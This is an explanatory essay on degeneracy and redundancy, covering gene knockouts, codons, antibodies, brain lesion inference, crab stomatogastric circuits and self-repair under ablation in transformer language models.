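# Degeneracy and redundancy as two relations between structure and function

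## The two relations and the terms needed to compare them

Degeneracy and redundancy are two relations that can hold between parts of a system when one part can do the work of another. Redundant parts are copies of each other, while degenerate parts differ in structure and have the same effect only some of the time. The distinction comes from biology, where Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued that researchers had long classified cases of degeneracy as redundancy, but it applies to any system whose parts can fail, such as a waterworks.

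Suppose a village gets its water from an electric pump, and the council wants a backup in case it breaks down. It could buy a second pump of the same make, able to carry the full flow alone, or build a tank on the hill that feeds the pipes by gravity whenever the pump stops. Either would keep the water running if a bearing wore out in the first pump. A power cut would stop both pumps, but the tank would supply water until it was empty. A casting flaw in that make of pump, or a mechanic who fits the wrong seal to every pump he services, can also disable both pumps without affecting the tank. However, the pump fills the tank, so if the pump were out for a month, the tank would run dry within days, while a second pump would keep working. The tank also can't supply a house that stands higher than it does, though a pump can. Neither backup would help if the main burst at the entrance to the village.

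Engineers call the power cut and the casting flaw common cause failures, which the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2022 safety and security glossary defines as failures of two or more components from a single event or cause. Nuclear plants rely heavily on standby pumps, and *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* (2003), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists 274 such events among pumps at American plants between 1980 and 2000. In 62 of them, every pump in the group failed. Wear and other faults internal to the pump were the most common cause, at about 39 percent, but none of those events disabled all the pumps. Shared maintenance linked the failures in 111 events and shared design in 76, and over half of the design-linked events were complete or nearly complete failures. Because the list includes only failures with a common cause, it doesn't show how often a spare pump started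 and worked. Still, it fits what the village should expect, which is that copies protect fairly well against wear but poorly against a mistake in their shared design.

Redundancy is the relation between identical elements that perform the same function, so that each can replace another in every context. Degeneracy is the relation between structurally different elements that yield the same output in some contexts and may yield different outputs in others. The two pumps are redundant even during the power cut, because neither delivers anything and swapping them would make no difference.

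Usage outside this debate is looser. In the IAEA glossary, redundancy can cover components that are "identical or diverse", so a safety engineer could call the pump and the tank redundant and add that they show diversity. *Networked buffering*, an article on robustness in complex systems, reserves redundancy for identical components with identical functions, but notes that other writers have called degeneracy "functional redundancy" or "partial redundancy". *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, on the immune system, makes the same distinction using boats, with twin engines as an example of redundancy and sails and oars as an example of degeneracy. The two relations are distinct only if redundancy is used in this narrower sense.

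Both definitions depend on two choices. The first is the output, the result used to judge whether two elements have the same function. The pump and the tank have the same function if the output is water at a tap in the valley, but not if it is water at the house above the tank. The second choice is the grain, the level of description used to pick out the elements. Two pumps of the same make are identical when described as pumps, though a close enough inspection of their bearings would find differences.

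The distinction has a new application in transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. When researchers remove a component from a trained transformer, the damage is sometimes smaller than the component's own contribution would predict, because other components change. This is known as self-repair. The other components may be copies of the missing one, or different parts whose output happens to match its output on the text at hand. It is unclear whether calculation can settle which they are. Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman defined numerical measures of both relations, R(X;O) for redundancy and D_N(X;O) for degeneracy, but it is not obvious that these can be computed for a network with billions of parameters. Both questions require some information theory and some knowledge of how a transformer works.

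### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is before anyone looks at it. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all the values. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability 1/2. Each contributes 1/2 × 1 to the sum, so the entropy is 1 bit. A trick coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of zero, and a report of how it landed conveys nothing, which is the contrast that opens the explanation in Nautilus' *How Shannon Entropy Imposes Fundamental Limits on Communication*.

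Now let the fair coin lie on a table. The upper face has 1 bit of entropy, and so does the hidden underside. But the pair of faces also has only 1 bit, because the coin can lie in just two ways. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (2021) uses this example to show that entropies do not simply add. The amount by which the separate entropies exceed the joint one is the mutual information:

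I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

The mutual information between the two faces is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) describes mutual information as the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning the other. It is symmetric, so each face is equally informative about the other. For two separate coins, the joint entropy is 2 bits and the mutual information is zero.

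Most cases fall between those extremes. Suppose a friend calls out which face of the coin is up and is wrong one time in ten, whichever face it is. Hearing the call reduces a listener's uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the call provides about 0.53 bits of information about the coin.

If two friends both have a perfect view of the toss, each supplies 1 bit about it, but together they still supply only 1 bit. Adding up their separate contributions therefore overcounts by 1 bit, and R(X;O) is based on this kind of overcounting. Sources can also give more information together than the sum of what they give separately. When two coins are tossed, seeing either one alone gives no information about whether they match, but seeing both settles it. Information that elements give jointly and none gives alone is called synergy.

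Mutual information measures how values vary together over many trials, but it does not show what causes what. This limit affects every measure built on it. Knowing which face of a coin is down reveals which is up, but the underside does not cause the upper face to be heads. Finding out what a component does to an output requires intervening on the component, which is unusually easy in a transformer.

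### What a transformer computes

A transformer language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From then on, each position in the text has a running total, called the residual stream, that every later component adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the components interact only through what they add to it and read from it.

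The components are arranged in layers; GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions. For the position it is updating, it assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, combines their information using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream. Separate sets of parameters determine which positions a head draws on and what information it takes from them. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add together. The MLP is a small network of artificial neurons that processes each position separately.

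McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer l as

z^l = z^(l−1) + a^l + m^l,

where z is the residual stream at one position, a is the joint output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP. Applied from the first layer to the last, the rule makes the final stream equal to the starting vector plus everything that any component has added. One can split this sum by layer, by head or, for the MLPs, by neuron, so the arithmetic leaves the choice of grain open.

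A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final stream into one score, called a logit, for each candidate token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to obtain probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so a single logit means little alone. The difference between two logits, however, equals the difference between the log probabilities of the two tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives this as the reason for using logit differences to study a model's outputs. If the logit for "baseball" exceeds the logit for "tennis" by 2, the model assigns "baseball" about 7.4 times the probability of "tennis" (e² ≈ 7.4). A logit difference is a convenient output in the sense defined above.

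Because the unembedding is linear, a researcher can pass one component's output through it to calculate how much that component adds to each logit. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents this method, called direct logit attribution, as a measure of a component's direct effect.

One complication is that the model normalizes the stream before the unembedding, dividing it by a measure of its size. In the variant called RMSNorm, the divisor σ is the square root of the average squared entry. (The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean.) The division makes each component's contribution depend on the others, when otherwise the contributions would simply add. If a stream has just two entries, and component A adds (6, 0) while component B adds (1, 1), the sum is (7, 1), σ is 5, and B's share after division is (0.2, 0.2). Without A, the sum is (1, 1), σ is 1, and B's share is (1, 1), five times as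 large even though B's output is unchanged. Real streams have hundreds or thousands of entries and many contributors, so removing one component usually shifts σ much less. McGrath and colleagues hold σ at its value from the undisturbed run, which makes the contributions strictly additive. Many models also normalize the input to every attention and MLP module, as in the design that *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets out, and holding the final σ fixed does not address those earlier divisions.

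### Ablation, and two ways of measuring its effect

To ablate a component is to replace its output while the model runs and see what changes. Three replacements are common. Zero ablation, which substitutes a vector of zeros, is the simplest and perhaps the crudest, because it removes the component's information about the text along with any roughly constant vector the component adds regardless of the text. Later components developed in training with that constant vector always present.

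Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many texts. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes what is specific to the current text. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to attention heads in a model that places digits in a grid. The drawback is that the average can be a value the component never produces.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the one it produced on a different text, so the replacement is at least an output the component actually produced. McGrath and colleagues use it on factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", whose correct continuation is "baseball". If the other text were about another baseball player, the replacement would restore the signal that the ablation is meant to remove. The effect also varies considerably between replacements,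 so the team drew them from 15 alternative prompts.

Whatever the replacement, there are two different effects to measure, and McGrath and colleagues define both by borrowing from the theory of causal inference. Let Y be the output, u the prompt, Z the component, and do(Z = z′) the act of setting Z to the replacement value z′. The total effect is

TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u).

Here every later component recomputes its own output from the altered stream, and the result includes all the consequences. The direct effect is

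DE = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u),

where M stands for all the other components and m(u) for the values they had in the undisturbed run. Everything else stays frozen, and only the component's own addition to the final sum changes. With zero ablation and σ held fixed, the direct effect is the component's direct logit attribution with the sign reversed.

The direct and total effects can differ widely. A head that works at the position of the name "Wagner" has no direct effect on the next token, because its output can reach the last position only through a later head, but its total effect may be large. For a head at the last position, suppose the logit difference between "baseball" and "tennis" is 5 and the head contributes 3 of it. Zero ablation then has a direct effect of −3. If the difference falls to 1, the total effect is −4, and later components must have depended on the head for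 another unit of the difference. If it falls only to 4, the total effect is −1, and changes downstream have restored 2 of the 3 units lost.

The last case, self-repair, also occurs in the village. If a pump delivering 100 litres a minute is removed, the tank opens as the pressure drops and the taps run as before. The direct effect is a loss of 100 litres a minute, but the total effect is zero, so an inspector who checked only the taps would conclude that the pump did nothing. The inspector also couldn't tell from the taps whether a tank or a second pump had made up the loss. That would require a change of context, such as a power cut.

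## Edelman and Gally's distinction and the biological cases behind it

In the 1990s biologists could delete, or "knock out", a chosen gene in a mouse, a fly or a yeast cell, and they hoped to learn what the gene did by seeing what went wrong without it. Often very little went wrong. Edelman and Gally, in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), point out that in some of this work up to 30 percent of the knockouts had little or no apparent effect. When researchers deleted more than 500 yeast genes one at a time, fewer than half of the deletions produced a growth defect. Later figures for yeast are similar. According to *Power provides protection*, only about a fifth of yeast genes are essential for growth, and about two fifths have no detectable effect when deleted under standard laboratory conditions.

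Edelman and Gally classify silent knockouts as cases of degeneracy. They reject the two conclusions researchers tended to draw, that the gene was useless or that it was "functionally redundant", meaning that another gene did the same job. A useless gene would have no protection against mutation and would decay over many generations, yet the silent genes are intact. "Redundant" suggests a spare copy, but the genes that compensate for a missing one often differ from it in structure and have other functions elsewhere in the organism. Edelman and Gally expected silent knockouts to show effects when tested in other environments.

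They were largely right about yeast. *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks* describes later work with a large collection of chemical and environmental stresses, in which nearly every gene turned out to be necessary for optimal growth in at least one condition. This is strong evidence that few yeast genes are useless, but weaker evidence for degeneracy, because losing a gene can have no visible effect when the cell doesn't need it in the conditions tested, even if no other gene compensates. *Large-scale 13C-flux analysis reveals mechanistic principles of metabolic network robustness*, which traced the flow of carbon through yeast cells, found that about half of the available metabolic reactions were unnecessary for growth on glucose. Metabolic genes seemed dispensable there mainly because their reactions were inactive. In *Plasticity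 of genetic interactions in metabolic networks of yeast*, Harrison, Papp and colleagues (2007) therefore ask whether a gene is dispensable because of the environment, because other genes compensate for it, or both, and only compensation involves a relation between parts.

### Codons, antibodies and a pair of fly genes

The oldest case is the genetic code. Cells read genes in three-letter units called codons. Of the 64 codons, 61 each specify one of 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have several codons. UUA and CUG, for example, both stand for leucine. Molecular biologists borrowed the word "degenerate" for this from physics, where different states are degenerate if they have the same energy. The two codons are equivalent if the output is the amino acid, but the same mutation can affect them differently. Changing the middle U to A turns CUG into CAG, which specifies a different amino acid,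 but turns UUA into UAA, which ends the protein early.

Antibodies, whose structure Edelman shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for studying, are another case of degeneracy. The body makes a huge variety of these proteins before it meets the microbes they will bind, and many structurally different antibodies can bind the same antigen, the molecule that provokes the immune response. *Networked buffering* notes that each receptor can also bind many different targets. Because their structures differ, two antibodies may bind the same virus equally well, but a mutation in the virus may leave only one able to bind it.

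The case closest to the knockout puzzle comes from the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Fasciclin I is a protein on the surface of nerve cells that helps them stick together. The Abelson kinase is an enzyme inside the cell that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. Embryos that lack only one of these proteins develop nervous systems without gross defects, but those that lack both have major defects in the pathways of their nerve fibres. An adhesion molecule and an enzyme are not copies of each other, so if each compensates for the loss of the other, the relation is degeneracy.

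It is less clear how they do so. Suppose that nerve fibres need 50 units of some guiding influence to grow correctly, and that each protein supplies 40 units while other sources supply 20. Removing one protein leaves 60 units, which is enough, but removing both leaves only 20. Neither protein changes what it does when the other is lost. A double knockout can't distinguish this case from one in which each protein contributes more when the other is missing. Both cases count as degeneracy if the output is a correctly wired embryo.

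Edelman and Gally give examples at many other levels, from protein folding to animal communication, where many different signals can carry the same message. The length of the list supports their view that degeneracy is widespread, but we can't tell from the list how widespread it is, because they chose the examples to illustrate the point.

### The argument from selection

Edelman and Gally also claim that degeneracy is necessary for natural selection and an inevitable outcome of it. They start from the fact that selection needs variation, since no member of a population could have an inherited advantage if all the members were the same. The variation must also be compatible with survival, and an organism would tolerate few changes to its parts if each part had a job that nothing else could do.

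The next premise is that selection acts on whole organisms and can't select single parts separately. A fly whose nerve fibres grow correctly passes on to its offspring the genes for every protein that guided the fibres, even if one protein would have been enough. An engineer who found two parts with overlapping jobs could remove one or give each a separate job, but evolution has no such step. Since mutation keeps producing structurally different parts with overlapping effects, and nothing separates their jobs, Edelman and Gally conclude that such parts will persist.

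Taken literally, the claim that degeneracy is necessary for natural selection is false. Selection needs only inherited differences in reproductive success. If a population of bacteria carries two versions of a gene, and only bacteria with one version survive an antibiotic, selection will eliminate the other version within a day of exposure, even if no part of the bacterium can stand in for any other. A more defensible claim is that populations need degeneracy to keep finding new forms over long periods without losing the ones that work.

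The biologist Andreas Wagner (2005) sets out two conflicting views of how robustness affects innovation. On one, a robust system should innovate less, because robustness makes many mutations neutral and selection can't act on neutral mutations. On the other, a mutation that leaves a system's main function unchanged may still alter other features, and those alterations can matter later.

Whitacre and Bender (2009), in *Degeneracy*, tried to separate degeneracy from redundancy with a simulation. Each simulated protein could contribute to at most two traits. In the redundant systems, proteins came in groups that shared the same traits, while in the degenerate systems their traits overlapped only partially. The researchers followed chains of mutations that left fitness roughly unchanged and counted how many distinct new phenotypes (sets of traits) lay one further mutation away. The redundant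 systems had very few, while the degenerate systems tended to have orders of magnitude more. Neither the size nor the layout of the network of neutral mutations explained the difference. This is good evidence that, in such a model, unlike parts make more new phenotypes accessible than copies do. But the count includes every new phenotype, useful or not, and the model evolves a single genotype, whereas natural evolution involves populations. The result supports the claim that degeneracy helps but falls well short of showing that it is necessary.

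The claim of inevitability has an internal problem. If selection can't favor a part whose work is also done elsewhere, it can't protect that part either. A mutation that disables one of two fully overlapping genes doesn't reduce the organism's fitness, so it can spread by chance and eliminate the overlap.

Yeast allows a test because its genome contains many pairs of genes that began as duplicates. In *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast*, Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010) used experiments that had deleted both genes in a pair, and looked for more harm than the single deletions would predict, as a sign that the genes backed each other up. They found backup in 39.5 percent of 266 pairs from a whole-genome duplication about 100 million years ago, 18.4 percent of 228 pairs from smaller duplications, and about 7 percent of randomly chosen gene pairs. In ten younger pairs that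 still had some backup, it was weaker the longer ago the genes had duplicated, with a correlation of 0.85. Li and colleagues conclude that backup is mostly temporary, although selection seems to have preserved it in some ancient pairs.

Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008) read the record differently. In *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, they found high levels of redundancy and argued that duplicates often fail to become independent even after very long periods. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis. Nearly two fifths of the pairs from the old genome duplication can still compensate for each other's loss, which is remarkable if one expected redundancy to decay rapidly. Most of the pairs cannot, however, so lasting redundancy does not seem inevitable.

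Two genes can continue to overlap in function if something other than the overlap preserves both. For example, if a gene with functions a, b and c is duplicated, and one copy loses a while the other loses c, the organism needs both copies, and they still overlap on b. Even then, a mutation could remove b from one copy, unless the same stretch of protein is also needed for a or c. Inferring degeneracy from selection therefore requires the extra premise that parts have several functions and can't easily lose one without damaging another. Many proteins probably meet this condition, but it doesn't follow from selection alone.

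Researchers sympathetic to Edelman and Gally also do not claim that degeneracy is inevitable. *Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2009), an opinion paper that gives degeneracy a central role in evolution, states that the reasons it is so common are unknown. Degeneracy may be the most likely result of random genetic change, selection may favour the robustness it brings, or chance may create it and later losses of function preserve it, as in the example of the three functions. *Networked buffering* adds that organisms probably acquired much of their degeneracy passively.

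The contrast with engineered spares also needs qualification. In Whitacre's account of standard planning, designers keep components simple, give each a single function, remove unwanted overlaps, and add copies where they expect failures. But engineers also choose unlike backups on purpose, because copies share faults, and the vehicles in a transport fleet can often replace each other for some journeys but not others. Organisms also contain real copies, such as the many pacemaker cells that generate the heartbeat. The more reliable difference is that only engineered systems have a designer who decides in advance what each part is responsible for.

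### Duplicate genes and distributed robustness

Extra copies of a gene can protect an organism against mutation, though whether they protect it more than unlike parts do is a separate question. *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* reports an experiment in which researchers gave cells either one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein and then mutated the genes at random. Fluorescence disappeared in 73.7 percent of the single-copy variants and 59 percent of the double-copy ones. Random mutation affects each copy separately, so if the copies fail independently, both should fail in 0.74², or about 55 percent of cases, which is close to the observed 59 percent.

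In the 2004 working paper *Distributed robustness versus redundancy as causes of mutational robustness*, Wagner compared two explanations of why natural genomes are robust to mutation. A gene may be dispensable because the genome holds a backup copy, or because robustness is distributed across many different parts that all contribute to a function. Using large-scale deletion studies and evidence of how far duplicates had diverged in function, Wagner concluded that distributed robustness was at least as important as duplication, and possibly more so.

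According to *Buffering by gene duplicates*, estimates of the share of yeast gene dispensability due to duplicates range from 23 to 59 percent in an analysis by Gu and colleagues, and from 15 to 28 percent in other studies. The carbon-tracing study is evidence against Wagner's view. After its researchers excluded the idle genes, duplicates accounted for most of the true robustness of yeast growing on glucose, and rerouting through alternative pathways for only about 25 percent. However, that study covers only metabolism on a single food, and the answer may well differ for other functions and conditions. For this reason, Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, insist that anyone making a claim about robustness should name the disturbance it refers to.

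Duplicate genes can be degenerate, so the distinction between duplicates and distributed robustness does not match the one between redundancy and degeneracy. *Feature Identification of Compensatory Gene Pairs without Sequence Homology in Yeast* comes close to equating the two distinctions when it describes distributed robustness as usually achieved through degeneracy. But genes that were identical when they arose may have diverged for 100 million years. Whitacre gives the example of the adhesins, a family of yeast genes whose proteins normally have distinct roles but can perform each other's functions when the cell makes them in different amounts. These genes are degenerate by the definitions used here, although a count of duplicates would include them under redundancy. *The extensive and condition-dependent nature of epistasis among whole-genome duplicates in yeast* likewise finds that whether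 duplicates compensate for each other can depend on the conditions, which would not be true of strict copies.

The studies of duplicates therefore set an upper limit on how much redundancy explains in yeast, at least for compensation between single genes. They don't measure degeneracy, which occurs among diverged duplicates as well as among unrelated genes. This evidence is largely consistent with Edelman and Gally's complaint about labels. Their broader suggestion, that degeneracy accounts for most silent knockouts, remains unproven, since many of the deleted genes may not have been in use under the conditions tested.

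### Versatile parts and partial redundancy

As described earlier, whether a part has several functions can affect whether overlap lasts. Neuroscientists call having several functions pluripotentiality, and it is separate from degeneracy. The tongue is pluripotent because people use it to speak, taste and swallow, but no other organ can replace it. Friston and Price (2001) argue in *Dynamic representations and generative models of brain function* that activity in a single cortical area can represent different things at different times, depending on how that area interacts with others.

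Whitacre and Bender build pluripotentiality into their definition of degeneracy. In *Networked buffering* they require that several parts can perform one function and also that each part can perform more than one, with the context deciding which it performs. If the parts have only a single function and are interchangeable in some conditions but not in others, they call the relation partial redundancy. (Their own usage wavers, since their simulation paper describes degenerate systems as "partially redundant".)

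This stricter requirement excludes some pairs that might seem degenerate. The village's tank has only one function, supplying water, but differs from the pump in when and where it can do so, so Whitacre and Bender would classify the pair as partially redundant. The same goes for two plant species that feed the same insects but tolerate different temperatures, if feeding the insects is the only function under consideration. Synonymous codons are doubtful cases because each specifies one amino acid. They qualify only if effects such as the speed of translation count as further functions. Antibodies easily meet the requirement because each can bind many targets. Whitacre and Bender maintain that most, though not necessarily all, of Edelman and Gally's examples meet it.

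They want it because it provides a form of robustness that single-function parts can't. For example, two workers might cover three tasks, A, B and C. The first can do A or B and is busy with B, and the second can do B or C and is busy with C. If A suddenly needs help while C has labour to spare, the second worker can move to B, which frees the first to move to A. Spare labour in C therefore helps A, although neither worker can do both tasks. This kind of reassignment isn't possible when each worker has only one skill, or when workers are in groups whose members all share the same two skills.

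They also tested this by simulation. Degenerate systems withstood more combinations of gene loss than redundant systems with the same total capabilities. But when only the proteins that shared a function with the lost ones could change their behaviour, the degenerate systems did no better than the redundant ones. Roughly half of their original robustness had come from reassignments further along the chain. This result depends on versatile parts, which the broader definition of degeneracy does not require, so the same benefits shouldn't be assumed for every degenerate pair.

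*Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses the same two terms differently, defining redundancy as inefficiency. In its example, a person who can lift a cup with either hand has a degenerate way of lifting it, and using both hands when one would do is redundant. The paper measures degeneracy by the entropy of beliefs about what caused an outcome, so degeneracy is 1 bit if the left and right hands are equally likely to have lifted the cup. It measures redundancy by how far the beliefs had to move from where they started. Neither measure depends on whether the two hands are copies, so this distinction is different from Edelman and Gally's.

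### Inference from brain lesions

Long before geneticists could delete a gene, neurologists inferred that a brain region was necessary for an ability if damage to that region (a lesion) took the ability away. Brain scanners later showed which regions were active while healthy people performed a task. Friston and Price, in *Modules and brain mapping*, recall an early hope that combining the two methods would identify the regions both necessary and sufficient for each task. They now consider that hope misguided. If either of two regions can support reading, neither is necessary, and with enough alternatives there may be no necessary region for any process.

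They put the difference in terms of probability. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that a patient has damage to region 1 and region 2, and suppose that the two kinds of damage occur independently. If reading needs both regions, the probability of a reading deficit is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

whereas if either region is enough, the probability is p₁p₂. With a 20 percent chance of damage to each region, 36 percent of patients would have a deficit if reading needed both, but only 4 percent if either would do. A study that recruited only patients with a single damaged region would find no deficits at all when either region is enough, and might wrongly conclude that neither has anything to do with reading. To find out, researchers need to compare patients who have damage to one region, to the other, and to both.

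Friston and Price illustrate this with three patients. One had damage that included the left putamen, left insula and left parietal cortex, and had trouble reading. The other two had damage to only some of these areas and read normally. Friston and Price infer that one reading pathway runs through the putamen and insula and another through the parietal cortex, and that either is sufficient for reading. Three patients is a small sample, and a larger lesion may do harm for reasons unrelated to the two pathways. But scans of healthy readers also support the inference, because people with more activity in the putamen tended to have less in the parietal cortex.

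Price and Friston, in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explain that imaging alone can't reveal degeneracy if healthy people activate more than one sufficient system at once, because the systems then look like parts of a single one. Uta Noppeney, Friston and Price, in *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004), add that each person may have only one system for a task, with different people relying on different systems. The same lesion would then end one person's ability to read and leave another's intact, although neither had a backup system. An average over patients would show a partial deficit that none of them has. Noppeney and her colleagues recommend studying variation between people and patients with several lesions, and alternating between lesion and imaging studies.

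Some researchers think the problem goes deeper than a shortage of the right patients. *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* describes a simulated network in which every conventional form of lesion inference readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. This included double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs one task but spares another, and a second lesion does the opposite. *From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies by arguing that their main contribution has been to separate abilities into components, wherever in the brain those components may be. That is a fair reply on behalf of psychology, but it gives up the claim to have found which region does what. According to *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, most lesion research still disturbs one element at a time, including modern experiments that switch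 off groups of neurons.

Sajid and colleagues use degeneracy to explain superadditive damage, where two lesions together do more harm than the sum of the harm each does alone. Redundancy explains it equally well, since two identical pumps would show the same pattern, so finding such damage after a double lesion does not distinguish degeneracy from redundancy.

Distinguishing degeneracy from redundancy requires a change of context, which for a patient means a different task. A reader who has lost the ability to recognise whole words can often still sound them out from their letters. This reader will read "mint" correctly but is likely to pronounce "pint" to rhyme with it. The two ways of reading produce the same output for regular words but different outputs for irregular ones.

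## When two parts count as different and two effects count as the same

The main objection to the distinction between degeneracy and redundancy is that everything seems to be degenerate, or nothing does, depending on whether one looks more closely at the parts or at their effects. Any two effects differ if someone measures them closely enough, and then no two parts ever do the same job. For example, a reader who sounds out "mint" letter by letter probably takes a little longer than one who recognises the whole word, so the two ways of reading give the same result if the output is the spoken word, but not if it includes the time taken. Parts also differ when examined closely. Even two pumps of the same make have slightly different bearings, so no part has an exact copy and every case of shared function becomes degeneracy.

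Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, discuss both problems in the control of movement. They point out that no two pools of motor neurons are identical, and that any two settings of a model differ because they contain different numbers. A strictly structural test would therefore count almost any two biological parts as different. For effects, they imagine that one configuration of the spinal cord bends a joint by 43 degrees and another bends it by 47. These effects count as the same if the output is the size of the movement and the tolerance is at least 4 degrees, but not if the output is the timing of the nerve signals.

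Whether a circuit counts as degenerate can depend on how much error is tolerated. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reports a search for the smallest set of neurons that could still perform a task in a simulated circuit based on a map of real neural wiring. With an error limit of 0.05, the search found only one minimal set. Two alternatives had errors of 0.078 and 0.090, so with a limit of 0.10 there were at least three sufficient sets of 148 or 149 neurons. *ApproxBrain* concludes that degeneracy is a property of the tolerance and not of the circuit alone. That is fair, but the tolerance only determines which result someone reports. Both results, one set found within 0.05 and three within 0.10, are facts about the circuit.

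### Whether connections belong to the part

The choice of grain can matter just as much. *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure* (Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two relations with five neurons, four of which send signals to the fifth. As Paclet and Duprat describe the example, the inputs are redundant in one version because each can make the fifth neuron fire by itself. In the other version, the inputs have different strengths and none is enough alone. Only certain combinations make the neuron fire, and those combinations are degenerate.

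Suppose the fifth neuron fires when its total input reaches 9. If its four inputs are 12 each, any one of them makes it fire, and they are interchangeable at any threshold. If the inputs are 8, 5, 4 and 3, the pair 8 and 3 makes it fire, and so does the pair 5 and 4. When the threshold rises to 10, 8 and 3 still work but 5 and 4 don't.

The two versions have the same sending cells and differ only in the strengths of the connections, called synaptic weights. Paclet and Duprat infer that the unequal inputs are degenerate only if the weights count as part of the structure, and that they would be redundant if the description covered only the cell bodies.

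They are right that the verdict depends on this choice, but the two descriptions aren't equally good. Redundant elements must be able to replace each other in every context. When a neuron dies, no other cell moves into its position and takes over its synapses. Other cells can compensate only through their own connections, and the input of 3 can't do what the input of 8 did. A description by cell bodies therefore treats some elements as identical even though they can't replace each other. It would be adequate for a surgeon who could transplant the cells and wanted to know whether each would work in every position.

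This suggests that a grain is too coarse if two elements have the same description but behave differently in a context that matters. A grain can also be too fine, for example if it separates the pumps by scratches on a bearing that make no difference to the water supply in any condition the village might face. These tests don't pick out a single correct grain, but they exclude the extreme ones on which the objection relies.

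### Twenty million versions of one circuit

In crabs and lobsters, a small cluster of nerve cells called the stomatogastric ganglion controls the stomach muscles. One of its outputs is the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with three model cells joined by seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens, and used five or six versions of each cell. They ran all 20,250,000 combinations.

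About 20 percent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed only if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst, fell within two standard deviations of the animals' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total. These circuits still included every combination of cells, and six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength tested, while the seventh was almost always weak. In one pair of circuits with very similar rhythms, every conductance the researchers displayed differed by at least a factor of three.

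Prinz and colleagues narrowed the range of outputs again. They chose a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and looked for others within 10 percent of each on all 15 features. The three groups had 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and most synapses in them still varied over the whole range.

These results largely answer the objection about effects. As the standard rose from the right order of bursts to a close match on 15 features, the number of solutions fell steeply, but their variety fell much less. The claim that different circuits produce the same rhythm therefore doesn't depend on one convenient tolerance, although requiring exactly equal rhythms might well have left no two circuits that matched. Nor does the claim depend on trivial differences between settings, since neighbouring nonzero strengths on the researchers' scale were about threefold apart.

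However, the researchers ran each circuit in only one condition. They noted that the set of solutions might shrink if the circuits also had to work under the chemicals that modulate the ganglion. Paclet and Duprat argue that the study established how many solutions there are and how far apart they lie, but not whether they are equivalent. If they are equivalent, any disturbance that ruins one will ruin all. Later evidence suggests they aren't. Powell, Marder and Nusbaum (2021) summarise work in which pyloric circuits with different conductances coped reliably with disturbances an animal normally meets, but broke down in different ways under extreme ones.

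Prinz and colleagues held the wiring diagram fixed and varied the connection strengths. *UNified FramewOrk for reguLatory Dynamics (UNFOLD)*, which studies networks whose parts activate or inhibit each other, instead keeps the numerical parameters constant and counts how many wiring patterns produce the same function. A connection with a strength of zero is the same as no connection, and both studies treat it that way, so strengths and wiring aren't cleanly separate levels of structure. This is another reason to be suspicious of a verdict that depends on including one and leaving out the other.

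### A hormone and a sensory neuron

Powell and colleagues experimented on another of the crab's stomach rhythms, the gastric mill rhythm. Researchers can start it by stimulating a neuron called MCN1 or by bathing the ganglion in a peptide called CabPK. The two methods produce similar rhythms through distinct circuits, with different cellular and synaptic mechanisms. The team disturbed both rhythms with a hormone and, separately, with a sensory neuron. The hormone made the rhythms differ, even though it activated the same current in the same neuron in both cases. The sensory neuron affected both rhythms similarly, although it acted through different synapses in each.

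One could easily have predicted the opposite from where each disturbance acted. Morozova and colleagues, who studied small circuits of gastric mill neurons, likewise conclude that the same disturbance can have very different effects depending on a mechanism that may not be visible in undisturbed activity.

Powell and colleagues call the two circuits degenerate whether they respond alike or differently. Paclet and Duprat instead call them degenerate under the hormone and redundant under the sensory input. They conclude that degeneracy is a relation between a system, an output and a perturbation, rather than a property of the system alone, as mass is.

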